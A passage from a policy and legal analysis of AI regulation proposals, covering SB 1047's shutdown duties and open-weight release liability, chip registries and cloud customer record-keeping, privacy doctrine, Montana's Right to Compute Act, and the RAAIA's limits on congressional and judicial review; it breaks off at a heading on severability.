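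The definition of a derivative model also changed. In February, it covered any copy, modified or not, and any combination of the model with other software, however much training somebody had added. From 5 June, it excluded models whose fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original's training computation. Later versions replaced that percentage with the fixed thresholds for fine-tuning.

### A university that downloads the weights

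Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at the price Encode Justice uses, and publishes the weights under a standard open licence. A private university downloads them, fine-tunes the model for medical research with 10^22 FLOP (about $10,000), and runs it on its own machines. A year later, a judge finds that the company broke the law and orders a full shutdown.

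Under the February text, the company's obligations depend on the meaning of "a person". On the narrow reading, the company shuts down the model on computers it owns or rents, and the university keeps running its copy. On the broad reading, the company should also have been able to shut down the university's copy, but the university could remove any shutdown mechanism the company had added to the software around the weights. Because the duty applied before training, the company could not lawfully have trained a model it meant to release openly unless it had first certified the model as safe.

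Under either reading, the university had no duty to install a shutdown switch, because the February text placed that duty on developers of original models. The bill did not say who could receive a shutdown order, but courts do not normally issue orders against an organisation that has broken no law and is not part of the case. The broad reading would therefore have blocked the release in advance without giving anyone a way to shut down the university's copy afterwards.

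The 5 June text would have protected this release, but not necessarily a more cautious one. If the company had given its weights only to researchers it approved, under individually negotiated agreements, the exclusion for standard licences would not have applied. If the university had then run its copy on a large commercial cluster, the copy would have been on computers held by a cluster operator and so within the definition, and the company might have needed a way to shut it down. A developer that limited access for safety reasons could therefore have had a heavier duty than one that gave its weights to everybody.

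Under the final text, the company has to stop any further training of the model and shut down its own running copies and any derivatives it controls, such as a version it hosts for a client. The judge could also order it to take the weights off its website. The university's copy keeps running, even if the judge has found the model dangerous. The university would become a developer with its own shutdown duty only if it fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $30 million.

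Renting machines for the fine-tuning would make no difference, because a cloud operator needed shutdown procedures only for customers using enough computing to train a covered model. The university used one ten-thousandth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. The final definition was therefore fair to the company and the university, but it gave the state no shutdown power over the copies that are hardest to control.

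### Building on a model that someone can withdraw

In June 2024, Y Combinator called the requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development" (GZERO Media, 2024). That was a reasonable description of the February text on the broad reading, but it was much harder to justify under the 5 June text.

Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, also said that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI, according to Brookings. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that no entrepreneur would build a product around an AI system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said kill switches would "decimate" the businesses that grow up around a model.

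Lofgren's argument is too broad, because many businesses already build on closed models that the developer can change or withdraw at any time. They accept the risk because the models are good or cheap. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, since a business may choose one because nobody can take it away. For example, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, customers lost access for 18 days, while a company running downloaded weights on its own machines would have kept its access.

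By the time Lofgren wrote, however, the bill did not clearly threaten this advantage. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, raised a similar concern, telling GZERO Media that the bill seemed to assume that makers of general-purpose models could control derivatives of those models. But the late June wording covered only derivatives that a developer already controlled.

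Defenders of the bill repeatedly said that the shutdown requirement would not apply to downloaded copies of a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the open-source community could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". According to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener said the bill required developers to shut down only the models in their possession, and that they were not responsible if someone changed an open model so much that it became a different one.

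Brookings was more careful and called it ambiguous whether Li had misrepresented the bill. She made her criticism after the late June amendment, which limited the shutdown requirement for derivatives to those a developer controlled but still listed "a covered model" without qualification. That phrase could have included a model whose weights were already public. This reading is fairly weak, because the bill classified an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy counted only if a developer controlled it. But legislators still added "controlled by a developer" in the final version, which suggests the earlier wording was not clear enough.

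Brookings also claimed that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required the developer to control the model, which is not true of the February wording. The critics were right that this first definition was dangerously loose. The defenders were right about the bill that reached the governor, and they had the better reading of the badly drafted text in between.

### The positions of the EFF and the ACLU

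The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *S.B. 1047* (2024), a letter to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March, took the formal position of "support if amended". EFF was less supportive of the bill than that label suggests. It said that it could not support the text as written and asked legislators to refocus the bill on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. That amendment would have removed nearly all of the safety rules.

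EFF objected to the shutdown requirement for cloud companies rather than the one for developers. It said the bill did not make clear how the Frontier Model Division, the attorney general or the police could demand a shutdown. It wrote that this "opens the door to troublesome government control over models" that people might be using for lawful purposes.

The text allowed the Division and the attorney general to request records from cloud companies, but gave neither the power to demand a shutdown. EFF was right, though, that it left an important question open. A cloud company had to be ready to act in an emergency, but the bill did not specify whether it had to obey a state official who telephoned and said an emergency had begun. Removing the word "emergency" made the duty depend less on an official's judgement, but the final text still did not specify who could ask for a shutdown. Requiring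 a court order would have answered EFF's complaint with little loss of safety, since a court can issue an urgent order quickly.

Hayley Tsukayama, who signed the letter, later told GZERO Media that open-source developers would find the bill harder to comply with. She said they make tools for others to use as they see fit, which makes it difficult to give assurances about the results, and that they often have less money for compliance or penalties. The $100 million threshold weakens the point about money, because a poorly funded project could not train a covered model. But such projects could still suffer if the large companies whose models they use stopped publishing weights.

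The Assembly committee's June analysis recorded the same "support if amended" position for EFF and Oakland Privacy, a local group. Neither that analysis nor the Senate committee's April analysis listed the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as a supporter or opponent. Most of the listed opponents were business associations.

### Liability for releasing weights

Even with a narrow definition of shutdown, a developer might have kept its weights private for fear of lawsuits. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but did not limit the duty to install safeguards in the same way. Before releasing a model, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions to that model, which is difficult when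 strangers run copies on their own computers.

Brookings conceded that this could make open release harder. It cited evidence that determined people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury that heard this evidence might decide that publishing a dangerous model's weights was careless, however good the original safeguards were. A company that has published the weights also can't respond to misuse by blocking an account or correcting the model, as it could if it hosted the model itself.

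The August amendments reduced the risk. The bill excluded harms to which the developer's model had not materially contributed, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable in that case.

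The final text might also have helped developers, because it counted fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy somebody had made dangerous for $2.50 was not a derivative. This may have been a drafting mistake, since Calvin described the $10 million limit only as a rule about who counted as a developer. Developers' lawyers could have argued from the wording, but it was not a reliable defence, because developers still had a duty of care over the original models they released.

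Many people who worked with open models expected the bill to discourage releases. Lofgren thought "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models". Some opponents feared that Meta in particular would close its models, and that start-ups that could not afford to train their own would have nothing to build on (Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*). R Street's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier.

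Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's general aim, but told Wiener on 8 August that it needed considerable improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI trains open models and Hugging Face hosts them. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, similarly predicted that the bill would suppress releases. He was head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image generators. These organisations understood how developers decide what to release, but they also had an interest in a steady supply of free models.

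As Brookings argued, the size of the effect would have depended on how much SB 1047 added to ordinary tort law. The bill probably would have added something, because the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $20 million from the company in the example for a first harmful violation and used the company's safety protocol and audit reports as evidence.

Lofgren pointed out that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. That recommendation is good evidence about the models people could download in 2024, but weaker evidence about the much larger models that SB 1047 covered. Lofgren allowed that the risks of releasing dangerous models might justify the precaution, but thought the evidence so far suggested otherwise.

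Many supporters saw discouraging some releases as the purpose of the bill. They wanted developers to hesitate before releasing a model that could help a stranger cause mass casualties and that nobody could recall. The narrower shutdown definition made the decision to release more important, since the law could do little about a model once people had downloaded it. The remaining objection is that a cautious company might also hold back a safe model, because it would bear the cost of a lawsuit while others received most of the benefit of free weights.

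### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran's July 2026 bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, revived the idea of a shutdown requirement in Congress. Under SB 1047, a developer would have decided when to shut down a model unless a judge intervened. The federal bill would let officials order graduated measures against a model.

Graduated measures address part of Lofgren's complaint. If an official can restrict a model without turning it off, businesses may be able to keep using it for harmless purposes. A limited order also restricts lawful expression less than a complete shutdown does. But officials may use a limited power more often, because it attracts less attention and seems easier to justify. An order also requires much less serious harm than the critical harms in SB 1047.

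EFF's 2024 objection to SB 1047 applies more directly to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would explicitly let officials demand a shutdown. SB 1047 left it unclear whether they could. The main civil-liberties question is therefore what evidence officials would need and how soon a judge could examine it.

The federal bill would face the same practical limit with open weights. Officials could order a company to stop serving a model and take down the download page, but the company could not switch off a copy that a university had already downloaded. To stop every copy, officials would need orders against the university and everyone else who had the weights. This limit is a strong argument for open release to people who fear government control of AI, and for acting before release to people who fear the model itself.

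## Tracking chips and cloud customers

Officials cannot license or stop a training run they don't know about. The largest runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, so both bills would have used hardware to identify developers. The RAAIA would have tracked the chips, and SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to keep records on their biggest customers.

### The RAAIA's chip registry

Chilson wrote in Reason that the RAAIA would create a registry for all high-performance AI hardware. He said it would be a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" a single covered chip without the required form. He put the verbs in quotation marks, so they presumably come from the bill, but the statement that this would be a crime is his paraphrase.

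Other accounts of the bill neither confirm nor refute Chilson's claim. Mowshowitz wrote one line about the section on hardware monitoring, asking which hardware counted. His list of crimes doesn't mention chip forms, though he skipped some offences that seemed standard to him. Green-Lowe disputed other parts of Chilson's essay but not this one. The bill therefore probably included a duty to report transfers of individual chips, but the penalty is less certain. Prosecutors might not have needed a special offence, because recklessly failing to meet a requirement was already a misdemeanour. Somebody who knew about the form and ignored it could have faced six months to a year in prison.

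The bill defined a "high-performance AI chip" by a technical threshold, which the Administrator could change by regulation. A threshold based on speed alone can cover ordinary products. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip exports to China, and the new performance threshold covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for video games. Under a similar threshold in the RAAIA, a student selling a used RTX 4090 would have had to file a federal form.

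A single chip poses no danger by itself. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip in 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic commonly used for training. Running constantly at full speed, it would take about 32 years to reach the RAAIA's lowest threshold of 10^24 FLOP and more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. The reason to count single chips is that a smuggler or a secretive developer could assemble a large cluster from many small purchases. A rule that applied only to sales of a thousand chips would be easy to evade by selling 999 at a time. That is a reason to make dealers report their sales, but it hardly justifies threatening prison for someone who gives away one chip.

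Jules Robins, who mostly admired the bill, doubted that hardware tracking would keep working. Robins pointed to new research from Google suggesting that developers could train a frontier model on many scattered computers without stockpiling specialised chips. Mowshowitz expected this method to remain too inefficient for training dangerous models for some time. If Robins was right, the registry would either miss such projects or have to cover ordinary computers, an expansion civil libertarians feared.

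Some advocates see chip controls as a way to avoid surveillance of people. CNAS (2024), a national security think tank, argued that without export controls, preventing malicious uses of AI "could require an intrusive surveillance regime" that would damage democratic values. It described growing interest in a better compromise, mechanisms built into data-centre chips. The argument is sound in that a chip's location reveals much less than a user's conversations, but it supports export controls more directly than it supports a register of every chip transfer between Americans.

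Later proposals mostly covered only large installations or exports. S. 5616, the Senate bill of December 2024, had a section on oversight of chips and cloud providers and defined a covered data centre using the same computing speed as SB 1047 (U.S. Congress). The Center for AI Policy's list of the main provisions of its 2025 bill, the RAIA, included know-your-customer standards for AI data centres but did not include a registry of individual chips.

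The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed it, citing an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. The fund said the technology needed no kill switches or backdoors. Supporters stressed that the bill covered data-centre chips and explicitly excluded consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. That exclusion would exempt the student's graphics card, which Chilson's account of the RAAIA left exposed.

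### SB 1047's customer records

Chilson attacked the chip registry but did not mention SB 1047's rule on customer records, which had a better chance of becoming law. The rule applied to companies that operated a computing cluster. The 5 June text on FastDemocracy defined a cluster as machines linked by a fast data-centre network and able in theory to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. That takes about 100,000 H100s, or half as many if the chips use simpler 8-bit arithmetic, and the bill did not specify which kind of arithmetic to count.

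When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to have written procedures for recording:

- the customer's identity and business purpose
- the means and source of payment, including card and account numbers or a cryptocurrency wallet address
- the email address and telephone details used to verify the customer's identity
- the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer used or administered the cluster, with the date and time of each action

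The operator also had to check the identifying information every year and assess whether the customer intended to deploy a covered model. The August version changed the test to whether the customer intended to train one, which made more sense for a rule meant to find developers.

The arithmetic shows how few customers the rule could reach. A cluster exactly at the line, running at its theoretical maximum, would need this long to perform 10^26 operations:

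10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

10^6 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 11.6 days

The cluster could serve at most 31 customers a year at that scale, even if they took turns using all of it without a break. Real training reaches perhaps 40% of a cluster's theoretical speed, so each run would take about 29 days and the cluster could serve only 12 customers a year. The bill's $100 million minimum also excluded students, hobbyists and nearly all start-ups.

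The rule had no time limit. A customer who rented a tenth of the cluster for 116 days at full speed would use just as much computing, so operators would have had to keep running totals. The test was whether the computing would be sufficient to train a covered model, whatever its actual use, so a drug company running enough molecular simulations would have counted too. The rule also called for details about a "prospective customer" but applied only once a customer used the computing, so a cautious operator would have questioned anyone who asked for a very large contract.

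The more serious weakness for the state was that the rule missed some of the most important developers. A company that trains models on its own machines has no cloud customer to identify. A developer could also split its work between several cloud companies, and the bill did not require those companies to combine their figures. The rule would have been most useful against an unfamiliar buyer, such as a front company for a foreign government, but few cloud companies would sell such a buyer $100 million of computing without checking who was paying.

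### What officials could see

Operators had to keep "appropriate records of actions taken under this section" for seven years and provide them to the Frontier Model Division or the attorney general on request. Collecting a customer's details was itself an action under the section, so officials could have asked for customer files, even though the wording could be read to cover only proof that a company had followed its own procedures. After legislators removed the Division in August, only the attorney general could request the records.

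The privacy objection is that officials could ask for these files without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing. A statement of business purpose may reveal an unannounced product. Years of access logs could show when a project began, which engineers worked on it and sometimes whether they were at home. The operator would see the files too, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing while developing or investing in AI models. A start-up might therefore have to describe its plans to a competitor.

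Critics also worry that once cloud companies have procedures for identifying customers, a later legislature can extend them to smaller customers at little extra cost. Identity records also make it easier to exclude a particular customer. Better records would have limited the damage from the June 2026 order against Anthropic, but they can also help an administration punish one company.

The August text reduced the risk to individuals by letting operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of information that identified a particular employee. But the access logs, which record individual sessions, remained.

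### Records held by someone else

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home or a laptop. Under the third-party doctrine, it gives much less protection to information a person has given to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery used defective subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in them, because they were the banks' business records and he had taken the risk that the banks would share them. The Court reached this result even though federal law required the banks to keep copies.

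The Court set a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained phone company records showing Timothy Carpenter's approximate location over 127 days. Five justices held that obtaining them required a warrant, because phones produce a detailed record of people's movements and are hard to live without. They called the decision narrow and left *Miller* in place.

A cloud customer's challenge under the Fourth Amendment would probably fail. The customer's name, payment details and business purpose are much like Miller's bank records. Access logs are a closer case, because they could show roughly where an engineer was on a particular night. But a company that rents $100 million of computing has made a commercial choice and would struggle to compare itself to someone who merely carries a phone.

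The cloud company would have a better claim. Los Angeles once required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four because hotel owners who refused could be arrested on the spot, without first having a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. SB 1047 didn't provide for arrests, and the attorney general would have had to sue to punish a refusal. But the bill gave a cloud company no clear way to contest a request before breaking the law by refusing it.

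California's constitution is stricter than the federal one. In *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974), detectives had obtained a lawyer's account statements from a bank just by asking. The state's Supreme Court held that customers reasonably expect their bank to keep such records private unless legal process compels their release. The federal Stored Communications Act also generally bars companies that sell computing to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, a court order or another exception.

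The objection about warrants is correct about SB 1047, which did not require them. Even so, officials who requested customer files without a warrant or subpoena would have risked a lawsuit. Legislators could have avoided most of the problem by requiring a subpoena that the cloud company could challenge before complying. This would have burdened the state little, because companies had to keep the records for seven years and would still have them after a short hearing.

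### Banks and the federal cloud proposal

Supporters of customer checks can cite the Bank Secrecy Act, which for decades has required banks to identify account holders and keep records. They can also note that SB 1047's list of records closely follows an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out that order. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal covered many more customers than SB 1047 did.

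| | SB 1047, June text | Federal cloud proposal | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be identified | Customers using enough computing to train a covered model | All foreign customers | All account holders |
| How long records are kept | Seven years | Two years after the account is closed or last used | Generally five years |
| Reports sent without a request | None about customers | Foreign customers training certain large models | Cash transactions over $10,000 and suspicious activity |
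| Source | FastDemocracy | Commerce Department | Bank Secrecy Act rules |

The federal proposal had no minimum amount of computing, so it would have covered a foreigner who rented one small server. It would also have affected Americans to some extent, because a provider has to ask every customer for some information to find out which ones are foreign. SB 1047 would have required more from far fewer customers, and providers would have had to keep the records longer.

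The Commerce Department took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump then revoked Biden's AI order, which was the main legal basis for the proposed reports on training. The proposed identity checks were based mainly on Trump's own 2021 order, which remained in effect.

Concern about foreign customers continued in export policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access to chips as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how much computing foreign users accumulate and what they do with it. A shipment can be inspected once, but these limits require cloud companies to keep checking how customers use the chips. The institute warned that such limits involve trade-offs with competitiveness and innovation.

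The comparison with banks also supports the critics' case. Banks have had to report cash transactions over $10,000 since the early 1970s, when that was enough to buy several new cars. The threshold has stayed the same through half a century of inflation, so a rule meant for exceptional transactions now covers fairly ordinary ones, without anyone having to vote for the change. Banks now file roughly 20 million of these reports a year.

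SB 1047 had some protection against gradual expansion. Because computing gets cheaper, a rule based only on 10^26 operations would reach smaller companies every year, but the bill also set a $100 million minimum, adjusted for inflation. The RAAIA had no comparable dollar limit on which systems it covered, and its Administrator could redefine which chips counted. The fear of expansion is therefore much more justified for the chip registry than for California's customer records.

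### The right to compute

Some state legislators responded to proposals for controlling AI by trying to limit in advance how the government could restrict computing. Montana's Senate Bill 212, the Right to Compute Act, became the first such law in April 2025. It treats owning and using computers as part of the rights to property and free expression. Any government action that restricts private ownership or use of computing for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

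This test is close to strict scrutiny, but a company can invoke it without first proving that its code or model weights are speech. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together conservative state legislators and businesses to write model bills, offers other states a Right to Compute Act with the same test.

Even so, Montana's law leaves room for regulation. Its examples of compelling interests include protecting people from fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, and managing risk where AI controls critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Preventing a biological attack is not listed, but the list is open-ended and a judge is very unlikely to consider that interest trivial.

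For critical infrastructure, the law as enacted requires the operator to have a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. An operator might well include a shutdown mechanism in that policy, but the law does not explicitly require one. Some descriptions of the law list it as a requirement, which seems to come from the bill as introduced. That version would have required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The original clause shows that supporters of a right to compute did not regard every shutdown requirement as an attack on liberty.

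SB 1047's record-keeping rule might have survived Montana's test. A court would first have to decide whether the rule restricted computing at all, since customers could still rent the machines by giving a name and a business purpose. If it did, the state could argue that the high threshold made the rule narrowly tailored, but it would have trouble explaining why officials needed access to the records without a subpoena. The chip registry would have done worse, because making it a crime to receive even one chip without a form restricts ownership directly, and a single chip poses almost none of the danger that would justify the restriction.

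Montana's law could not have stopped the RAAIA, because a valid federal statute overrides state law. It also does not firmly bind Montana's legislature, which can later amend or repeal it. The law mainly affects state agencies and local governments, and neither had proposed a chip registry.

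## Limits on review by courts and Congress

The main checks on the RAAIA's agency would have come from Congress, which can cancel an agency's rules, and the federal courts, which can set them aside. State laws such as Montana's could not have restrained the agency. When the bill came out, Chilson posted part of its section 6 on social media and said it tried to "route around any potential checks from Congress or the courts". Mowshowitz had skipped that section on his first reading and relied on a summary from Google's chatbot Gemini, which described a "balance of power" with Congress. After seeing Chilson's post, he went through the clauses one by one, defended most of them, some with misgivings, and conceded one.

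### Why CAIP wanted rules that could change quickly

Under section 6, the Administrator could change the bill's technical definitions by regulation. CAIP argued that definitions suited to current AI might be outdated in two years and irrelevant in five. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a model below a fixed threshold may be as dangerous as the models Congress originally had in mind. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly told California's expert group on frontier models that it expected any numerical threshold to become obsolete and wanted definitions that officials could update quickly and easily.

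Congress often delegates this kind of decision. LawAI cites federal pesticide law, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the responsible agency declares to be one. An agency normally has to propose a binding definition and take public comments before adopting it, although Congress can change that procedure. The RAAIA would have shortened the notice period. A commenter called this "really wild" on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's review, *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*.

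Other legislation leaves more of the decision to elected politicians. S. 5616 would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend new definitions to Congress every two years (U.S. Congress). California's SB 53 requires a state department to make recommendations every year, starting by January 2027 (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). Updating the law this way is slower, and a legislature can ignore the advice, but no official can extend the law alone.

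### Congress's power to cancel a rule

Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress. A major rule, usually one with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, generally cannot take effect for 60 days. Congress can cancel a rule by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

The RAAIA would have let the Administrator skip the 60-day wait by telling Congress that the delay would interfere with containing a major security risk. This change was smaller than it sounds, because the president can already waive the wait by executive order for an emergency or for national security, and an agency can skip it when it has good cause to forgo public comment. The bill would have given a version of the president's power to an appointee.

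Congress could still have cancelled the rule afterwards, as the clause stated, so Chilson was wrong to write in Reason that the bill tried to exempt the Administrator from the Congressional Review Act. Green-Lowe did not correct this error in his letter. Mowshowitz was also wrong to think a court could review the Administrator's finding of a major security risk. The Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it, and the bill classed this finding as one of them. A company could have sued only over the rule itself.

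The clause that Mowshowitz gave up concerned rules that Congress had already cancelled. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency may not reissue such a rule in "substantially the same form" unless a later law authorises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress* notes that the act does not define this phrase, and counts two rules that agencies had reissued by January 2021. One was a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on disclosure by energy companies. Another law required the commission to have such a rule, but the Congressional Review Act forbade it to repeat the old one. Coglianese (2023) argues that the commission could resolve this conflict through the act's imprecise wording, which Congress chose.

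The RAAIA replaced the imprecise wording with a number. A new rule would not count as substantially the same if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20%. Suppose the agency lowers the threshold for medium-concern systems from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and Congress cancels the change. The agency could come back with either of these:

0.8 × (5 × 10^23) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

1.2 × (5 × 10^23) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

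A company planning a run of 7 × 10^23 FLOP would have to register under the rejected rule and under both replacements. The first replacement is stricter than the rule Congress rejected, because the clause did not require the agency to concede anything. The agency could also keep the rejected threshold and raise a material fine from $100,000 to $120,000. Developers were increasing the computing in their largest training runs four- to fivefold a year in 2024, so a 20% difference in computing amounted to six or seven weeks of growth.

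Mowshowitz called this "clearly shenanigans" and wanted the clause removed. He proposed that an agency flag any rule that might resemble a rejected one, so that Congress could send it back. Congress could not do that alone, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must pass a law, with the president's signature or over a veto, to overturn an executive decision.

Courts would probably have honoured the 20% clause, because Congress can define in one statute a phrase it used in another. The drafters cited the wrong subsection, 802(b)(2) instead of 801(b)(2), but they quoted the phrase, so a judge would have known what they meant.

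Congress could have cancelled the replacement rule too, but a resolution needs the president's signature as well as the approval of both houses, as bankregblog explains in *Substantially the Same*. Presidents rarely sign resolutions cancelling their own agencies' rules, and nearly all successful resolutions have come soon after the White House changed parties. A new president's Administrator would be unlikely to revive the cancelled rule, so the clause would have mattered more years later, when another president could bring the rule back with a small change.

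### The instruction to read the act broadly

One paragraph of section 6 was titled "Major Questions Doctrine", after the rule that agencies need clear authority from Congress to make the most important decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal, because the plan relied on a vague and rarely used part of the Clean Air Act. CAIP tried to prevent a similar defeat. Its text declared that Congress meant to delegate power over the major security risks of advanced AI, authorised the agency to make policy judgements about safety measures, and added that the act "shall be interpreted broadly".

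The declaration would probably have worked for the powers the bill spelled out, such as refusing a training permit. Eleven weeks after CAIP announced the bill, the *Loper Bright* decision ended judges' deference to agencies. Under that decision, Congress may still leave some decisions to an agency, including the definition of a term, and judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and given sensible reasons. The Administrator's power to update thresholds would therefore have survived.

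The instruction to interpret the act broadly would have achieved less. Judges would have considered it, but they would still have decided for themselves what the act meant, and a general instruction carries less weight than a clear grant of authority. The same paragraph of the act also limited the agency to "the methods described in this Act". If the Administrator had tried to ration electricity to data centres, for example, a company could have cited that limit in court.

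Mowshowitz hoped the paragraph would make readers uncomfortable, since it was meant to give the agency as much discretion as possible until Congress passed another law. He accepted much of it anyway because he did not believe Congress could keep up with AI. His view of Congress is fair, but it also supports the critics, because a legislature too slow to update a threshold will be just as slow to restrain an agency that overreaches. The original law therefore needs firm limits.

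### Lawsuits against stricter rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, skipped a required procedure, exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The judge can send a rule back if the agency gave no good reason for it, and the company challenging it does not have to show that the country would be safe without it.

The RAAIA would have barred courts from weakening or setting aside any rule that made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, unless there was "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would not pose major security risks or that the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. That standard is well above the usual civil test of whether something is more likely than not.

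If the agency had chosen the threshold of 5 × 10^23 FLOP because of an arithmetical error, a company challenging it under ordinary law could probably win by pointing out the error. Under the RAAIA, the company would also have had to prove that leaving models between 5 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP unregistered posed no major security risk. Chilson's complaint about having to "prove a negative" fits this clause well, although it misdescribed SB 1047.

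Mowshowitz first thought a judge would laugh at the clause, and he was surprised by Gemini's answer that courts would respect it. He disliked the clause but thought its two exceptions left reasonable room for review. Gemini's answer was probably right about questions of fact. Congress can limit judicial review of agency decisions, and courts already apply the same standard, clear and convincing evidence, elsewhere. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court required Microsoft to meet that standard to prove that another company's patent was invalid.

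Courts would have been much less willing to apply the clause to questions of law. Whether a rule exceeds an agency's powers depends mainly on what a statute means rather than on evidence, and *Loper Bright* requires judges to decide that for themselves. Courts would also have looked for a way to hear constitutional claims, most easily by holding that no Administrator has authority to violate the Constitution. A developer could therefore still have argued that a stricter rule infringed its freedom of speech, although the company with proof of an arithmetical error would have been in a worse position.

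The clause protected only stricter rules, so if an Administrator relaxed a threshold, opponents could have challenged the change under the ordinary standard. According to the LessWrong commenter, the agency would also have needed special findings to relax a rule but not to tighten one. The commenter called this a "one-way ratchet" and said regulation does not usually work that way. Jules Robins mentioned another safeguard against leniency, a second agency official with legal standing to contest an Administrator who was not cautious enough.

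Ordinary law treats making and repealing rules more evenly. In 1983, after the Reagan administration dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, the Supreme Court ruled that an agency must justify repealing a rule just as it must justify making one. But federal law forbids the Department of Energy from weakening appliance efficiency standards, and a federal appeals court enforced that ban in 2004 when the department tried to relax a standard for air conditioners. Courts would probably have enforced the RAAIA's milder preference too.

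That would have made it one of the bill's more effective constraints on later administrations. A president elected on a promise to loosen AI rules could have appointed a new Administrator, but the new Administrator would have needed findings to support each change. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 instead favors loosening. Its under secretary could increase the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Higher thresholds cover fewer companies. Neither bill's preference suits the technology particularly well, because cheaper computing is a reason to raise thresholds and more efficient training is a reason to lower them.

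### Fees and fines

Most federal agencies depend on money that Congress approves each year, which gives legislators a regular chance to punish an agency they dislike. Chilson wrote in Reason that the agency proposed in the RAAIA would instead be funded by its own fees and fines. No one at CAIP publicly disputed this. Mowshowitz noted that the bill did not set the fee amounts.

A lawsuit against this arrangement as a whole would probably have failed. In May 2024, the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which takes its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. The justices held, by seven votes to two, that the Constitution requires only a law that identifies a source of public money and authorises spending it for particular purposes. The bureau's funding was capped, so an unlimited claim on fees would have been somewhat easier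 to attack. But in 2025 the Court also upheld charges on phone companies that had no fixed dollar limit, because the law confined them to what a subsidy programme needed.

Fines are harder to defend than fees as a source of agency funding. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction because the mayor who tried the case was paid partly out of the fines he imposed. In 1980 the Court let a Labor Department office keep penalties for child labour violations, but the office's officials acted more like prosecutors than judges, and the penalties made up less than 1% of its budget. If the RAAIA's agency had decided who paid large fines and relied on that money for its budget, a company could have argued that its hearing was unfair.

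Chilson was right that such funding weakens Congress's control and gives an agency a reason to impose penalties. But fees could also have made the agency lenient, because only a few companies train frontier models and an agency that depended on their applications might have been reluctant to drive them away. Congress could still have changed the funding by passing a law, and it would have received a yearly report with statistics on the agency's work.

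### The severability clause

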